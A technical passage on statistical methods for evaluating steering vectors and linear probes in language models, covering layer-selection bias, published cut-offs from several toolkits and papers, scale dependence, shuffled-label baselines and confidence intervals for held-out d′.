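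1. the change in the model's behaviour when the vector steers it
2. the effect size on new examples that differ in kind from the training examples
3. the effect size on the 10% of examples set aside

This order makes sense because separation is an imperfect guide to steering. But if the user neither runs a steering test nor supplies the new examples, the choice depends on a usually small set of examples much like the training ones. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, only 10 of each are set aside, and a measured effect size of 4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.5.

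The steering test uses five questions on which the unsteered model shows little of the trait. At each layer between 30% and 60% of the way through the model, the toolkit tries five steering strengths. It keeps the vector that raises a judge's trait score the most while coherence stays above 77 out of 100.

In a 28-layer model, this means about 40 combinations of layer and strength. If none of them had any effect and the average over five questions varied by chance with a standard deviation of 9 points, the best of 40 independent averages would still show a rise of about 19 points. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but testing the winning vector on new questions is still worthwhile.

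For monitoring, ewernn sets the cut-off at zero, treating a positive projection as a sign of the trait and a negative one as a sign of its absence. If projections average 12 for texts with the trait and 4 for texts without it, the monitor will flag almost everything. The *Probes & sweeps* documentation for steerkit, a similar toolkit, advises against comparing raw projections between texts without calibration.

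steerkit sets aside 20% of the pairs and ranks layers by AUROC on them. If the user sets nothing aside, it falls back on the training score, with the limits described earlier. The tool in Implicit Personalization's *Probes* also tests on 20% of the examples, but ranks layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Labelling everything positive therefore scores only 50%, even if most examples are positive. Both tools choose the layer on the same examples that they use to report its score, so the reported score is somewhat optimistic.

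### The cut-offs that exist

The table lists five proposed rules. The first comes from *amygdala*, a personal project that builds vectors for emotions and states of mind from short stories. The second comes from *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, the forum post discussed earlier that compared steering with ablation. The third comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. The last two, from Rotalabs' *Core Concepts* (a guide to another toolkit) and from steerkit, limit how strongly to steer.

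| Measure | Cut-off | Models and layers | Test of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance among positive activations on the first principal component | Above 0.7 is clean, below 0.4 is fragmented | Any model, middle one of the chosen layers | None given |
| Cosine between the difference of means before and after removing the main within-class variation | At least 0.80 to keep the original vector | Llama-3 (layer 12), Gemma-2 (layer 18) and Mistral-7B (layer 14) | Only on the cases used to set it |
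| Highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer | Below 0.05, steering fails; above 0.1, it probably works | Set on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-1.5B and Pythia-2.8B | On Qwen-7B and Llama-8B |
| Multiple of the unscaled difference of means | Above 2, text may become incoherent | Any model and layer | None given |
| Perplexity of steered text divided by that of unsteered text | At most 1.5 | Any model and layer | None given |

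None of these quantities changes if we multiply every activation by ten. But the rule for multiples of the vector assumes that nobody has rescaled the vector.

#### Variance on the first component

*amygdala* calls a vector clean if the first principal component of the positive activations, the direction along which they vary most, accounts for more than 70% of their variance. This is meant to show that the positive examples are consistent. But the calculation first subtracts the average positive activation, so it measures how the positive examples differ from each other, not how they differ from the negative ones.

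The rule can therefore misclassify both fragmented and clean traits. In the earlier example, a trait has two equally common forms, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). All the variation among the positive activations lies on the line between these points, so the share is 1 and the rule classifies the trait as clean. If a trait instead shifted every activation by exactly the same vector, and the rest were equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, the first component would account for only about 11% of the variance with 11 stories. The rule would classify this trait as fragmented.

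The share also depends on the number of stories, *n*. It can't fall below 1/(*n* − 1), so it is always 1 for two stories and at least 0.5 for three. A trait needs at least four stories before it can count as fragmented under the rule.

*amygdala* also counts a vector as contaminated if its cosine similarity with another concept's vector is above 0.8, and as essentially a single neuron if its cosine similarity with that neuron's output direction is above 0.6. The project reports no test of these cut-offs, so they are best treated as one developer's rules of thumb.

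#### Cosine after removing within-class variation

The forum post's rule is meant to detect confounds. The researcher removes the direction along which activations vary most within the classes, recomputes the difference of means, and uses the new vector if its cosine with the original is below 0.80. Either way, the researcher then ablates the chosen vector and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero.

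The procedure classified all 22 cases in the post correctly, accepting the 17 directions that reduced the behaviour and rejecting the other five. But the author chose the cosine cut-off of 0.80 after seeing these cases. Every cosine was either below about 0.55 or above about 0.92, so any cut-off in between would have given the same results. The author doubts that 0.80 will work for traits other than refusal and sycophancy.

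The rule also relies on the confound being the main source of variation within the classes. In the earlier sycophancy example, the vector was 3*s* + 6*l* + 2*w*, where *l* is the direction for length. If length varies most within the classes, removing it leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.52, and the rule correctly rejects the original. If length hardly varies within either class, the rule will probably miss the confound. If the strength of the trait itself varies most, the rule may remove the trait, although the ablation test should then reveal the mistake.

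#### Logit-lens accuracy

The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures how often the correct next token gets the highest probability, and takes the highest accuracy at any layer. Random guessing would score close to zero because there are about 256,000 possible tokens.

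This cut-off has the best evidence of the five. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that had an accuracy near zero and didn't steer. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

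Some concepts pass the cut-off even though steering has little effect on them. Gender, for example, had an accuracy of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of the target word by only 0.012. The paper attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, which it says left little room for improvement. That can't be the whole reason, because the probability could still have risen by 0.6.

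The rule doesn't apply directly to behavioural traits, since a flattering reply, for example, has no single correct next token. The paper suggests ways to extend the rule to longer answers but doesn't test them systematically.

The same study gives a reason to doubt any cut-off for probe accuracy. A logistic probe classified examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so every layer would have passed a 90% cut-off, even though steering at the early layers had no effect.

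#### Limits on steering strength

Rotalabs describes adding 0.5 to 1 times the unscaled difference of means as having a subtle to moderate effect, and adding 1 to 2 times as having a strong one. steerkit scales its vectors to length 1 and uses a strength of 2 unless the user calibrates it. If the difference of means has length 8, a strength of 2 moves the activations by 16 units in Rotalabs' toolkit but by 2 in steerkit.

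To calibrate steering strength, steerkit chooses the largest value that keeps the text's perplexity within 1.5 times its unsteered level. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. By default, the check uses four prompts and 30 tokens per reply. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so text that passes may still be poor.

Other researchers set cut-offs on a judge's scores instead. *traitinterp* requires a coherence score above 77, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* requires scores above 85 for both fluency and adherence to the prompt. The second paper also varied its cut-off. On its emotion data, its own method always came first, but its lead over the best alternative grew from 48 to 75 percentage points as the cut-off became stricter. Reporting results at several cut-offs keeps a comparison from depending on one arbitrary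 number.

### Why a cut-off for contrast does not transfer

Contrast depends on how the researcher scales the direction. In the table, the difference-of-means vectors for two traits have norms of 8 and 4, and the standard deviation along each vector is 2.

| Scaling | Contrast, first trait | Contrast, second trait |
|---|---|---|
| Direction scaled to length one | 8 | 4 |
| Unscaled difference of means | 64 | 16 |
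| Class means set to −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both traits pass a cut-off of 10 if the researcher projects onto the unscaled vector, and both fail otherwise. The scaling also changes how the traits compare. The first trait has twice the contrast of the second with a unit direction, four times the contrast with the unscaled vector, and the same contrast when the class means are fixed. *d*′ is 4 for the first trait and 2 for the second in every row.

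Even if everyone used a unit direction, one cut-off would not suit every layer and model, because activations differ in size between them. The number of examples also matters. In the earlier calculation, a trait that made no difference to the activations had a norm of 9.1 with 100 examples per class, while a real trait had a norm of 4.9 with 1,000. A cut-off of 8 would accept the first and reject the second. A fixed cut-off for training *d*′ would fail in the same way, and one for SNR could too, since noise alone adds about 1/*n* to it.

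There is no good evidence for choosing one cut-off over another. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and how well steering worked across 50 behaviours, although they may have measured separation by a judge's score instead of contrast.

Percentage cut-offs can be just as hard to transfer, because the number of directions they remove depends on how the variance is spread. *Gemma Emotion Vectors* applies Anthropic's threshold to Gemma-2-27B, removing the leading principal components of neutral text that together explain at least half of its variance. This removes one direction if a single component explains half the variance, but 50 if 100 components explain equal shares. Any part of the emotion that lies in those directions is removed too.

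#### Setting a cut-off for one purpose

Held-out *d*′ doesn't depend on scale, so we can work out the value a particular monitoring task requires. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses show a trait, and the projections of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. With *d*′ = 4 and a cut-off halfway between the class means, the monitor flags 98 of the 100 responses that show the trait and about 225 that don't, so only 30% of its alarms are correct. This might be acceptable if a person reviews each alarm, but not if the system blocks every flagged response. If half of all responses showed the trait, 98% of alarms would be correct at the same *d*′.

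There is no similar calculation for steering, because *d*′ doesn't measure how the model responds when we change its activations.

### Using shuffled labels as a baseline

Instead of a fixed cut-off, we can compare a score with the values it takes when the labels are random:

1. Calculate the score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping the classes the same size, and repeat the whole calculation, including computing the direction and choosing the layer.
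3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. If there are *k* of them, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/1,000.

If no shuffle matches the real score, the *p*-value is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the activations differ between the classes. Implicit Personalization's tool can compute a baseline of this kind and subtract it from the scores it displays.

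The shuffled-label baseline adjusts for the number of examples and dimensions. In the earlier calculation with 100 examples per class, the real trait had a norm of 9.9, while noise alone would give 9.1. The difference is small, but 9.9 is clearly above chance because nearly all shuffled norms would fall between 8.9 and 9.3. Probe training accuracy would be 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, giving a *p*-value of 1.

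A researcher who reports the best score across 28 layers has to compare it with the best score across those layers in each shuffle, not with the score at one fixed layer.

#### Paired examples

If the examples come in pairs, such as two answers to the same question, we should swap the labels at random within each pair. This reverses the sign of some pair differences and keeps the questions balanced between the two labels.

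Shuffling labels across all the examples can hide a real difference. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each pair difference has length 8, and the mean difference has length 2. Randomly swapping labels within pairs gives norms of about 0.8, so the real norm of 2 is well above chance. But if the questions vary widely and activations typically lie 30 units from their class mean, shuffling across all the examples gives norms of about 4.2, which would make the real norm look smaller than chance.

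#### Responses that share a prompt

Shuffling individual responses can also make a result look more certain than it is, because responses to the same system prompt are not independent. Swapping the labels of whole prompt pairs avoids this problem. Five pairs allow 32 combinations, but only 16 are distinct because reversing every label gives the same norm. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, so five pairs can't reach significance at the usual 5% level. Ten pairs allow 512 distinct combinations and a *p*-value as low as 0.002.

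A test in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* has a similar problem. The test shuffled each concept's steering effects across layers 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real correlation between steering effect and logit-lens accuracy. But neighbouring layers give similar results, so the test overstates the evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges.

#### Random directions

The forum post *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* uses random directions as another baseline. It compares its concept directions with ten directions drawn from a normal distribution to check whether an arbitrary direction would separate the test examples equally well.

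A random direction would be a poor baseline for training scores because it isn't fitted to the data. In the 100-example calculation, even the nonexistent trait has a training *d*′ of about 9 along its own vector, but only about 0.1 along a typical random direction. The vector would seem far better than chance despite being pure noise. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem because a new direction is fitted after each shuffle.

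#### Held-out *d*′ with an interval

A direction can have a small *p*-value and still be inaccurate. The real trait in the 100-example calculation would easily pass the shuffling test, but its vector has a cosine of only 0.40 with the true direction and a held-out *d*′ of 1.6. So we should also report the signed *d*′ on held-out data, with a confidence interval.

For *n* independent test examples per class with normally distributed projections, the standard error of *d*′ is about

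√(2/*n* + *d*′²/(4*n*))

With *d*′ = 4 and 50 test examples per class, the standard error is 0.35 and the 95% interval runs from about 3.3 to 4.7. If each question has several responses, we can use a bootstrap instead. We draw held-out questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the responses to each question together, then recalculate *d*′. We repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval applies to one particular vector on new questions, and doesn't show how much the vector would change with new training data.

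#### What shuffling cannot detect

A shuffle test can't distinguish the trait from a confound, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every difference between the classes. In the sycophancy example, length and warmth raised *d*′ from 3 to 7, so the confounded vector would pass by a wider margin than the clean one. A dataset whose classes differed only in length would pass too. Held-out *d*′ has the same weakness if the held-out examples share the confound, so both tests need the checks described earlier, such as matched pairs.
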